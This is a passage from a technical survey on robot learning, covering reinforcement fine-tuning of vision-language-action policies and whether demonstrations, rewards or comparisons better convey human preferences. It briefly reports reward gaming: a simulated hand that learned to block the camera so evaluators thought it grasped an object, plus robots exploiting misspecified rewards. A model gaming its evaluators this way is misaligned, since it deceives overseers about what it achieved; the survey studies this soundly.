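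The extra input changes how often the policy chooses each action. Suppose that at some point in the fold, 80% of the recorded attempts use a slow grip and 20% a quick one, and that the value function rates 30% of the slow grips and 90% of the quick ones as better. Among the actions rated better, the share of quick grips is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%.$$

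Asking for "better" actions thus more than doubles the use of the quick grip. After another round of practice, the data contain more quick grips, so the share can rise again. But if no attempt or correction contained the quick grip, the policy could not learn it from the ratings.

### Results of the practice

Amin and colleagues tested π*0.6 on a pair of stationary arms. They compared the final policy with the policy from step 2, which had the same pretraining and task demonstrations but no practice.

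| Task and time limit | Practice data | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | Two rounds of 300 episodes, no corrections | Throughput up by about 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 s | 450 episodes, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso, 200 s | 414 episodes, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
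| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box, 600 s | Two rounds of 600 episodes, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput about doubled after an initial drop |

Final success rates were around 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These long runs are evidence of endurance but don't provide a success rate.

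The T-shirt task gives the clearest evidence that rewards improve on imitation alone, because nobody corrected the robot during it. On the other tasks, the robot received both corrections and rewarded practice. No baseline imitated the corrections without using the value function, so the results don't separate their effects. Two other ways of learning from rewards, AWR and PPO, reached far lower throughput on the T-shirt data, which suggests that performance depends on how a policy uses its ratings as well as how much it practices.

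In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 episodes, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text of *π*0.6* presents this as reinforcement learning without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test. The result shows that practice can remove a specific fault, but it is weak evidence that practice can do so without human help.

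### Commercial use of π0.6

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use π0.6 at customer sites. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. The charts label the policies "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), which here means further behaviour cloning on demonstrations, so these are not results for π*0.6 or its reward-based training.

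Adding Weave's own data to the pretraining halved the number of interventions per load of laundry and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes. Ultra's remote operators step in when the policy makes a mistake, and their interventions become training data for the next version. This lets Ultra finish customers' orders while it collects corrections, but it has to keep operators on call.

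Other companies use failures more loosely. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a common routine among its partners, who collect demonstrations, train a policy, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. If the robot can't fold a garment that arrives inside out, the next demonstrations can include more such garments.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning under shift

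A controlled comparison can show which kinds of robustness come from practice. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a VLA called OpenVLA to pick up an object and put it on a plate in simulation. Training covered 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions.

The supervised version learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program. Adding more, up to 64,000, improved it little. The reinforcement version began with 140 demonstrations and then practised, earning a small reward for holding the correct object and a larger one for placing it. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected and less likely otherwise, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

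The table shows averages of the success rates that Liu and colleagues measured for each type of shift. The last two columns show those averages divided by the success rate under normal conditions.

| Type of shift | Supervised | Reinforcement | Success kept, supervised | Success kept, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Visual (5 tests) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 82% | 82% |
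| Objects, receptacles and instructions (7 tests) | 54.0% | 72.8% | 69% | 78% |
| Positions and movement (3 tests) | 39.8% | 78.3% | 51% | 83% |

Reinforcement learning did not make the policy more robust to visual changes. The policy trained with it scored higher with new tables and image noise, but only because it was already better under normal conditions. Reinforcement learning did help with unfamiliar objects, raising success from 45.3% to 71.4%, and it helped most when the robot or the object was out of place. From unfamiliar starting poses, success was 79.7% with reinforcement learning and 33.9% without it. When the object moved to a new place during the task, the rates were 74.5% and 28.6%.

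This pattern fits the account of compounding error. The planner's demonstrations followed narrow paths and probably never included a failed grasp. Practice took the arm through a wider range of positions and taught it to try again after a failure. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the training and obtained results close to the originals.

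The comparison may still exaggerate the benefit for household robots. Human demonstrations can include recoveries that a planner's demonstrations lack, and interventions could add more of them. OpenVLA also predicted one action at a time from a single image, so its errors may have compounded more than those of a policy with action chunks would. Liu and colleagues tested only pick-and-place tasks, and none on real robots.

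Visual changes remain a problem for later policies. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) addresses them by training the policy on pairs of scenes. Training encourages the same action in both scenes if the difference between them is irrelevant, such as a new background, and different actions if it matters, such as a moved object.

Practice also doesn't necessarily stop a policy from relying on the wrong cue. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) examined π0.5 after PPO training on the standard LIBERO tasks. On tests with swapped objects or new tasks, every score stayed within 4 percentage points of its value before PPO, and the final scores ranged from only 16.0% to 55.4%. In the practice scenes, a policy that ignores the instruction and reaches for the usual place can still earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't discourage this behavior. Liu and colleagues varied objects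 and positions during practice, which may explain why their policy became more robust.

### A robot that generates its own corrections

A robot might learn recoveries without a person at the controls if a program could work out what the robot should have done. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system from three neural networks: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts the outcome of an action, and a value model that estimates progress. They pretrained all three on about a million samples from videos of people. The robot then handled objects on its own for three hours to adapt the dynamics and value models to its body and typical failures.

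For each task, the policy first learned from 25 human demonstrations. It then went through two rounds of 20 practice episodes. After each round, the system processed the failures as follows:

1. For a moment in a failed episode, it finds a moment in a successful one with similar progress and a similar image.
2. It generates several candidate action chunks by blending what the policy would do in the two situations. Copying the successful action directly might not suit the current scene.
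3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each candidate, and the value model selects the best.
4. The selected chunk replaces the failed action in the training data.

Across seven real-world tasks on two robots, successes rose from 42 to 85 out of 105 trials (40% to 81%). The tasks included putting socks in a drawer and taking a drink from a microwave. On the five tasks with the mobile robot, the average success rate rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round and 85.3% after two.

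A version of RECAP without human corrections reached 61.3% on those five tasks. Chen and colleagues explain that ratings of failed attempts mainly teach a policy what to avoid, whereas their system also proposes what to do instead. RISE, which trains on imagined rollouts, was the best rival method at 76.0%. With 75 trials per method, the difference between that and their system's 85.3% could be due to chance.

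The researchers also tested the proposed corrections directly. They put the robot back into 30 failed situations and had it carry out one corrective chunk before the policy resumed. The robot recovered 19 times with the highest-rated candidate, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest. The choice of candidate also affected training. Policies trained on randomly chosen candidates succeeded 52.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% without any corrections.

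Most of the useful corrections came from small errors. Among 37 failed episodes that the researchers examined, all 14 with small deviations produced training data, compared with 10 of the 15 with larger ones. In the other eight, the task had become impossible, but the system still accepted corrections for 18% of the frames after the error. These made up about 7% of all the corrections used in training. The method cannot teach a robot to recover from an irreversible error, such as breaking a mug, and it may fail to detect that the error is irreversible.

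No operator corrected the robot during these rounds, but people still recorded the demonstrations, reset the scene after every attempt and labelled the outcomes.

### The costs of practice

Practice takes a lot of robot time. If every episode of box assembly had lasted the full ten minutes, one round of 960 episodes would have taken 160 hours, not counting resets. A shirt-folding task is easy to reset because someone can crumple the shirt again. Cleaning up spilled soup in a kitchen takes longer, and a broken glass has to be replaced.

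Simulation avoids these problems but requires a realistic model of the task. It also suits methods that need a lot of practice. In Liu and colleagues' tests with new objects and tables, reinforcement learning overtook supervised training after about 400,000 steps. A real arm acting five times a second would need about 22 hours for that many steps, even without pauses. *VLA-OPD* (2026) attributes the need for so much practice to rewards that arrive only rarely. It proposes that a trained teacher network guide the policy's actions throughout the policy's own rollouts, much as the expert does in DAgger.

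Trying new actions can be dangerous in a home, so π*0.6 explores cautiously, relying on the policy's own randomness and on human corrections to find better behaviour. This avoids wild movements but makes the robot less likely to discover a very different solution. Like a success rate, the reward also doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones, because every failed episode gets the same final penalty. A developer could penalise breakage more heavily, but somebody would have to label it, and even then the score might not capture what an owner wants.

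Finally, training a policy on one task can make it worse at others. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a simulated policy learned two new block-stacking tasks to 93% success, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, with six of those tasks dropping to zero. In a related test on a different robot setup, mixing in the policy's own rollouts of the old tasks raised success on them from 21.4% to 36.0%, still far below the original level. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting on real-world data when supervised training moved from one set of demonstrations to the next.

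Reinforcement learning on a policy's own rollouts may cause less forgetting. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) bases this expectation on findings from language models, and some robot experiments support it. However, according to *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, tests on closely related tasks tend to underestimate forgetting. A robot that has practised folding one family's laundry should therefore be retested on its other chores before anyone relies on it for them.

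## Do demonstrations convey preferences more directly than rewards?

A policy can improve beyond its demonstrations by practicing with a reward, but only if somebody first defines what counts as better. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) mentions two cases where such a definition failed. A simulated robot meant to slide a block on a table learned to slide the table instead, and a simulated car rewarded for speed learned to spin in circles. Demonstrations seem to avoid this problem because people can often show what they want even if they can't write it down.

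The argument that demonstrations convey preferences more directly than rewards rests on four claims:

1. Demonstrations show what the person whom the robot serves wants.
2. The learning algorithm recovers that preference, and not accidents of the demonstrator's behaviour.
3. What it recovers still holds in new situations.
4. Rewards lose more of the preference than demonstrations do.

### Three meanings of "directly"

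"Directly" can mean that few steps of inference lie between the person and the robot's behaviour. Behaviour cloning has the fewest, since training turns the recordings into a policy with no step in between. But the trained network has no separate part that represents what the demonstrator wanted, so nobody can read, check or change that preference. Using a reward takes more steps, because a person has to write the preference as a formula and the robot then has to learn how to earn the reward, but anyone can inspect the formula.

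"Directly" can also mean that a minute of human effort yields more information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between pairs of video clips. They estimate that 5,000 choices take about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each. Each choice supplies at most one bit of information. If a twenty-second mug demonstration singled out one of 1,000 equally likely preferences, it would supply about ten bits, and a person would need at least ten choices, or 36 seconds, to supply as much. The demonstration is faster in this example, but a second one just like it would add almost nothing. Choices between videos of a robot folding laundry would take far longer than 3.6 seconds.

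Finally, "directly" can mean that there are fewer ways for the result to go wrong. This meaning matters most to an owner, and whether it holds depends on all four claims.

### Whose preferences a demonstration shows

Most people who record demonstrations for household robots will not live with those robots. Sunday, for example, relies on more than 2,000 paid contributors. A contributor may fold a shirt the fastest way, or the way the company asks, in which case the recording conveys the company's idea of a folded shirt, much as a written reward would.

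Preferences also differ between households. If 70% of the recorded homes keep mugs in a cupboard and 30% keep them on a shelf, and the policy's input doesn't distinguish between them, an accurately cloned policy will choose the cupboard about 70% of the time in every home, which matches neither group's preference.

People may not demonstrate what they prefer. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive through 14 traffic situations in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. They tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also believed the style they preferred was theirs, but their beliefs had little to do with how they had actually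 driven.

A car that copied these students perfectly would have driven too aggressively for them. The group was small and young, and they drove in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. Still, there could be a similar gap between what people do and what they want from a robot in a kitchen, where someone who bangs cupboard doors may not want a robot to do the same.

Clumsy controls distort demonstrations further. Palan and colleagues asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low over the table and clear of a box. They steered the arm with a keyboard, and many struggled. Each person used two systems, one that inferred a reward from five demonstrations and another that inferred it from one demonstration and 15 choices between possible movements. Palan and colleagues had picked these numbers so that both systems worked about equally well for a simulated user, which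 means that 15 choices replaced roughly four demonstrations for that user.

The participants judged that the robot trained partly on choices did the task better, and they preferred that system by a significant margin. They did not find it easier to use, partly because the computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each question.

One reply is that many preferences don't depend on who records them, since hardly anyone wants a broken plate. For the rest, owners could add demonstrations of their own. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested whether a policy can learn preferences this way. Their simulated tasks add three kinds of preference to an ordinary chore: how the arm moves (such as staying away from the stove), how it carries out a skill (such as lifting a mug by its handle), and what suits a described user (such as a coaster for someone who protects table surfaces). The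 preference is part of the written prompt. The satisfaction score over $N$ trials is

$$\text{SA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{task } n \text{ completed}]\; d_n, \qquad d_n \in \{0, \tfrac14, \tfrac34, 1\},$$

where $d_n$ grades how well the robot met the preference. Before any training on preferences, π0.5 scored between 19% and 25% on the three kinds. After fine-tuning on demonstrations that followed the preferences, it scored between 77% and 85% on the same tasks and layouts.

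Demonstrations can therefore teach a preference when they match it. In this test they matched because a program generated them to satisfy the stated preference, whereas an owner using a joystick would be less consistent.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Even a demonstration that shows exactly what the owner wants doesn't show which of its features matter. Behaviour cloning copies the operator's pauses and detours along with the things the operator cared about. Li and colleagues found that this makes preferences hard to separate. They trained π0.5 on demonstrations that satisfied two preferences and on others that satisfied only the first. When they asked for the second preference alone, the policy completed the task in 37.5% of trials but never satisfied that preference.

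Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. A policy can then learn to maximise that reward. But Ng and Russell (2000) showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. They proposed choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour scores as far above the alternatives as possible.

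Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a trajectory $\xi$, meaning everything that happens in one run,

$$R(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

For a robot that stacks plates, $\Phi_1$ might count the plates on the right stack and $\Phi_2$ might count the hard landings. The algorithm then only has to find the weights $w$.

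Many methods also allow for mistakes by the demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the formulation that was then the most popular. A simple model of this type makes better behaviour more likely but not certain:

$$P(\xi \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If one of two ways to put down a plate earns one more point than the other, the person chooses it 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 95% when $\beta = 3$.

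Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and some disappears when the algorithm observes the person in more varied situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a kind that no amount of observation removes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which covers all the reasoning, biases and clumsiness that turn wishes into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

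Suppose an operator always puts heavy plates down with a bang. At least four explanations fit everything the operator does:

| What the operator wants | How the operator chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Undamaged plates in a neat stack | Sensibly, but clumsily with heavy plates |
| Nothing | The same way whatever the reward |
| Exactly the action taken, in every situation | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
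| Anything except the action taken | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not favour the first row. A short program can construct the other three from the policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in any reasonable programming language, these three are close to the simplest explanations. They argued less formally that the sensible explanation is more complex because it has to specify human biases in detail. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

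The result doesn't rule out inferring preferences in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods can perform well on many well-specified problems. They also observe that people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. A robot's developer can build in such assumptions. For the plates, it may be enough to assume that operators don't want to damage what they handle.

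Another reply is to ask the person what they want. A person's answers are part of their policy, so the proof applies to them too, and this approach also needs an assumption. But it is easier to believe that people usually answer a simple question truthfully than that they steer a robot arm almost perfectly.

Behaviour cloning avoids the problem of separating wishes from mistakes, but it copies the mistakes. Information about the quality of demonstrations can help. *T-REX*, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), infers a reward from demonstrations ranked from worse to better. The ranking shows which changes improve behaviour, and taking those changes further may improve on even the best demonstration. On two simulated tasks, running and hopping, policies trained on this reward did significantly better than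 the demonstrations. π0.7 uses quality labels to add similar information without inferring a reward.

### Preferences in new situations

A copied movement suits the situation in which it was recorded, but a reward such as "one point for each plate on the right stack" applies to a shelf of any height. A robot that can practise or plan with a new shelf can find new movements that earn the reward. This is a common reason for learning a reward instead of a policy, and it is consistent with the finding that practice made a VLA more robust to displaced objects.

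A reward can also be wrong in a new situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward includes no penalty for it. If lava lies on the shortest route, a robot that maximises this reward goes through it.

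Their remedy treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, not as its definition. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote and $w^*$ the weights she intended. The model assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\Phi(\xi)\,]\big),$$

where the average is over the paths that $\tilde w$ produces in the environment she had in mind. That environment contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it explain her choice equally well. Suppose that the two are equally likely, that crossing the lava costs either 10 points or nothing, and that a detour costs 2. Crossing then has an expected cost of 5, so the detour is better.

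In a simulated grid world, a cautious planner based on this inference avoided lava, even when the robot had no sensor category for it. The same caution could make a household robot avoid a harmless new rug.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found a good approximation to this calculation. The program works out how the robot would behave under the written reward in the original environment, then treats that behaviour as if the engineer had demonstrated it. On this account, a written reward guides the robot no better than demonstrations from the original environment would in situations the engineer never considered. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) suggests writing a separate reward for each of several environments and combining them as evidence, which covers more situations.

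Inferred rewards fail in similar ways. In the study by Palan and colleagues, the reward inferred from demonstrations alone often gave too much weight to avoiding the box. In one test scene the box stood closer to the robot than in training, and with some participants' rewards the arm didn't try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues expect better features and more varied training scenes to correct this. The problem was much smaller for rewards inferred from both demonstrations and choices.

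Preferences learned by cloning demonstrations don't transfer reliably to new layouts either. When Li and colleagues changed the layout but kept the tasks and preferences the same, the fine-tuned π0.5's satisfaction score fell from 82% to 28%. Most of this loss came from failing at the chore itself, since task success fell from 85% to 37%. When the robot completed the task, it still scored about three quarters of the maximum for satisfaction, compared with 97% in familiar layouts. For roughly the same number of demonstrations, using more layouts worked better than collecting more demonstrations per layout. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without a preference also helped, probably because the contrast made it easier to learn which part of the behaviour belonged to the preference.

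### What rewards lose

A reward conveys only the preferences its author includes. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a reward for setting a table should cover the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, who wouldn't like a knife pointed at them. The reward in π*0.6 covered only success and speed. Training also makes omissions worse because it searches for high-scoring behaviour, which may not produce the intended result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust to collect it again.

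People can compare examples of behaviour instead of writing a reward formula. Christiano and colleagues trained a network to score behaviour and used the scores as the reward. They fitted the scores to predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model, which RoboArena uses to rank policies. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* reports that this sometimes worked better than the task's usual reward, because the evaluators' choices shaped the behaviour better than the written formula did.

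It also describes a failure in which a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to block the camera's view of it instead. This made the hand look as if it had a grip, and the evaluators, who judged from the video, rewarded it. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

This is strong evidence that rewards lose more information about preferences than demonstrations do. Cloning would be unlikely to produce the trick, because demonstrators actually grasp the object and training doesn't search for ways to satisfy an evaluator. But demonstrations lose other information, including the demonstrator's reasons, how much each detail matters, and which alternatives would be worse. An operator who moves the arm around a rug may want to protect it or may find that route easier.

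Comparisons have a similar weakness. As Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, comparisons don't let people explain their choices. In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to use a spatula to move toast to a plate. In one run, the robot might use the spatula properly but drop the toast, while in another it might deliver the toast with its gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic. It is hard to say which run is better overall.

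FPL lets people name the qualities they care about and choose the better run for each. For the toast task, people made 295 comparisons between runs and used 41 labels, with about five judgements per comparison. Each judgement took less time than a single overall choice, because people could make several after watching the videos once. A reward model learns to score runs for each quality. The policy then trains on all the runs with these scores as extra inputs, and a user can request high scores when running the robot.

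On four real tasks, FPL averaged 38 percentage points more than the next-best method, with 20 rollouts per method on each task. A simulated task that involved putting two objects into the right containers shows more clearly where the gains came from:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4% |
| Success labels and time, as in π*0.6 | 17% |
| FPL's reward model, with a different way of training the policy | 18% |
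| One overall choice per comparison | 73% to 79% |
| FPL | 84% |

Most of the improvement over cloning came with comparisons of any kind, and the last few points could be due to chance. The third row shows that a good reward model is not enough if the policy makes poor use of it. Behaviour cloning also had no practice runs to learn from. The table therefore shows that feedback can greatly improve a policy that starts from poor demonstrations, but not that a comparison carries more information than a demonstration.

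Separate scores also let users request behavior that no demonstration shows. In another simulated task, the demonstrations placed a nut quickly on the left peg and slowly on the right one. FPL learned to place it quickly on the right peg. The same policy could also use the left peg when the researchers changed the requested scores.

Preference feedback takes time to collect. According to *SmoothVLA* (2026), rewards are difficult to specify for long tasks, while good data on human preferences about robot movements is expensive to collect. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation, which omits the reward model and trains the policy to favour the preferred run over the rejected one. This method still needs pairs of runs, which *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*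 (2025) calls infeasible to collect under the same conditions in the real world. That paper uses human interventions as the source of preferences instead.

### Treating all feedback as evidence

Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence about what a person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea to many other kinds of feedback. They assume that a person chooses an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and that each option corresponds to some robot behaviour $\psi(c)$. The probability of the choice is then

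$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

If an option corresponds to several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The kinds of feedback differ in the set of options and in what each option means for the robot:

| Feedback | Options | Corresponding behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
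| Comparison | The two runs on display | The chosen run |
| Push on the arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to match the push |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Stop there, or carry on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that fits the words |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does with it in the training environment |

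A robot can combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, if the pieces are independent given the reward. On this account, a demonstration and a written reward are both evidence of the preference, not the preference itself. Which one is more informative depends on how much information the robot already has.

A demonstration usually rules out more possibilities than a comparison, because the person has chosen it over every other trajectory rather than just one. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best feedback at first, when little was known about the reward, but comparisons were better later, for fine adjustments. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that demonstrations give broad but noisy information and may miss some aspects of the reward, while comparisons can isolate an ambiguous detail. *Learning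 Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that it is most efficient to collect demonstrations first and then well-chosen comparisons.

In simulations by Palan and colleagues, their method reached the same accuracy with one demonstration and ten comparisons as it did with comparisons alone numbering 30 in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in an arm task. In the arm task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

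The weak point of this approach is the model of the person. Suppose an operator stacks white plates on the left shelf only because the right shelf is out of reach. If the model assumes the operator could have used either shelf, the robot infers a preference the operator doesn't have. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

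### Sorting plates by size or by colour

Suppose an operator records fifty demonstrations of sorting plates into two stacks. All the large plates are white and all the small ones are blue, so every recording fits both "sort by size" and "sort by colour". If the household then buys a large blue plate, the recordings don't determine which stack it belongs in.

A cloned policy puts the plate on one of the stacks, depending on which cue the network happened to learn. As with the coffee robot, neither held-out demonstrations nor more recordings of the same kind would help. A run-time monitor might detect that the plate is unfamiliar, but it couldn't determine where the plate belongs.

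Inverse reinforcement learning at least makes the uncertainty explicit. Both rules explain the demonstrations equally well, so if they were equally likely beforehand, they remain so however many demonstrations the robot sees. The robot can then ask which rule is right instead of guessing. It could also start from general knowledge. If four in five households sort by size, size is the better guess, but it would be wrong in one household in five.

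One comparison can nearly settle the matter. The robot shows the owner two videos, one with the large blue plate on the stack of large plates and one with it on the stack of blue plates. Suppose that the right stack earns one point, the wrong one earns none, and $\beta = 3$, so the owner picks the video that matches their rule 95% of the time. If the owner picks the first video,

$$P(\text{size} \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.953}{0.5 \times 0.953 + 0.5 \times 0.047} \approx 95\%.$$

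A second answer of the same kind raises this probability to 99.8%. The first question provides about 0.73 bits of information, while another demonstration with the old plates provides none. Even if the robot had started with four-to-one odds in favour of size, one answer favouring colour would reduce the probability of size to 17%.

The videos have to show the new plate, because both rules lead to the same stacks with the old ones. They should also differ only in where the robot stacks the plate. If the robot puts the plate down gently in one video and drops it in the other, the owner may choose based on gentleness instead of sorting. FPL's separate questions about sorting and gentleness would prevent this confusion.

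The owner could also say "sort by size", which takes about a second and needs no videos, but the policy has to act on the words. In tests by Li and colleagues, π0.5 without preference training completed every task that came with a preference about skills, but its satisfaction score was 25%, the same as if every run had earned the lowest grade above zero. Hints are harder to follow than explicit requests. For example, "The mug just came out of the microwave" implies that the robot should use the handle. On prompts that stated the preference in passing or only hinted at it, the policy fine-tuned only on preference demonstrations scored 43%, and one that also trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations scored 70%.

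Taking instructions literally can also cause errors. For example, a robot can obey "don't put large plates on small ones" by doing nothing. Jeon and colleagues' model can avoid this mistake because it compares the instruction with what else the owner could have said. An owner who wanted the robot to do nothing would probably have said so.

An instruction can also be turned into a reward. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava et al., 2026) uses general-purpose AI models to translate a preference stated in everyday language into reward code. Across 116 preferences, the resulting behaviour succeeded 87% of the time on average, and human satisfaction was 86%. For the plates, such code could award a point for each plate that lies on others of the same diameter. The fifty demonstrations would still be useful because they show how to grip a wet plate and set it down, which is much harder to put into words than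 the sorting rule.
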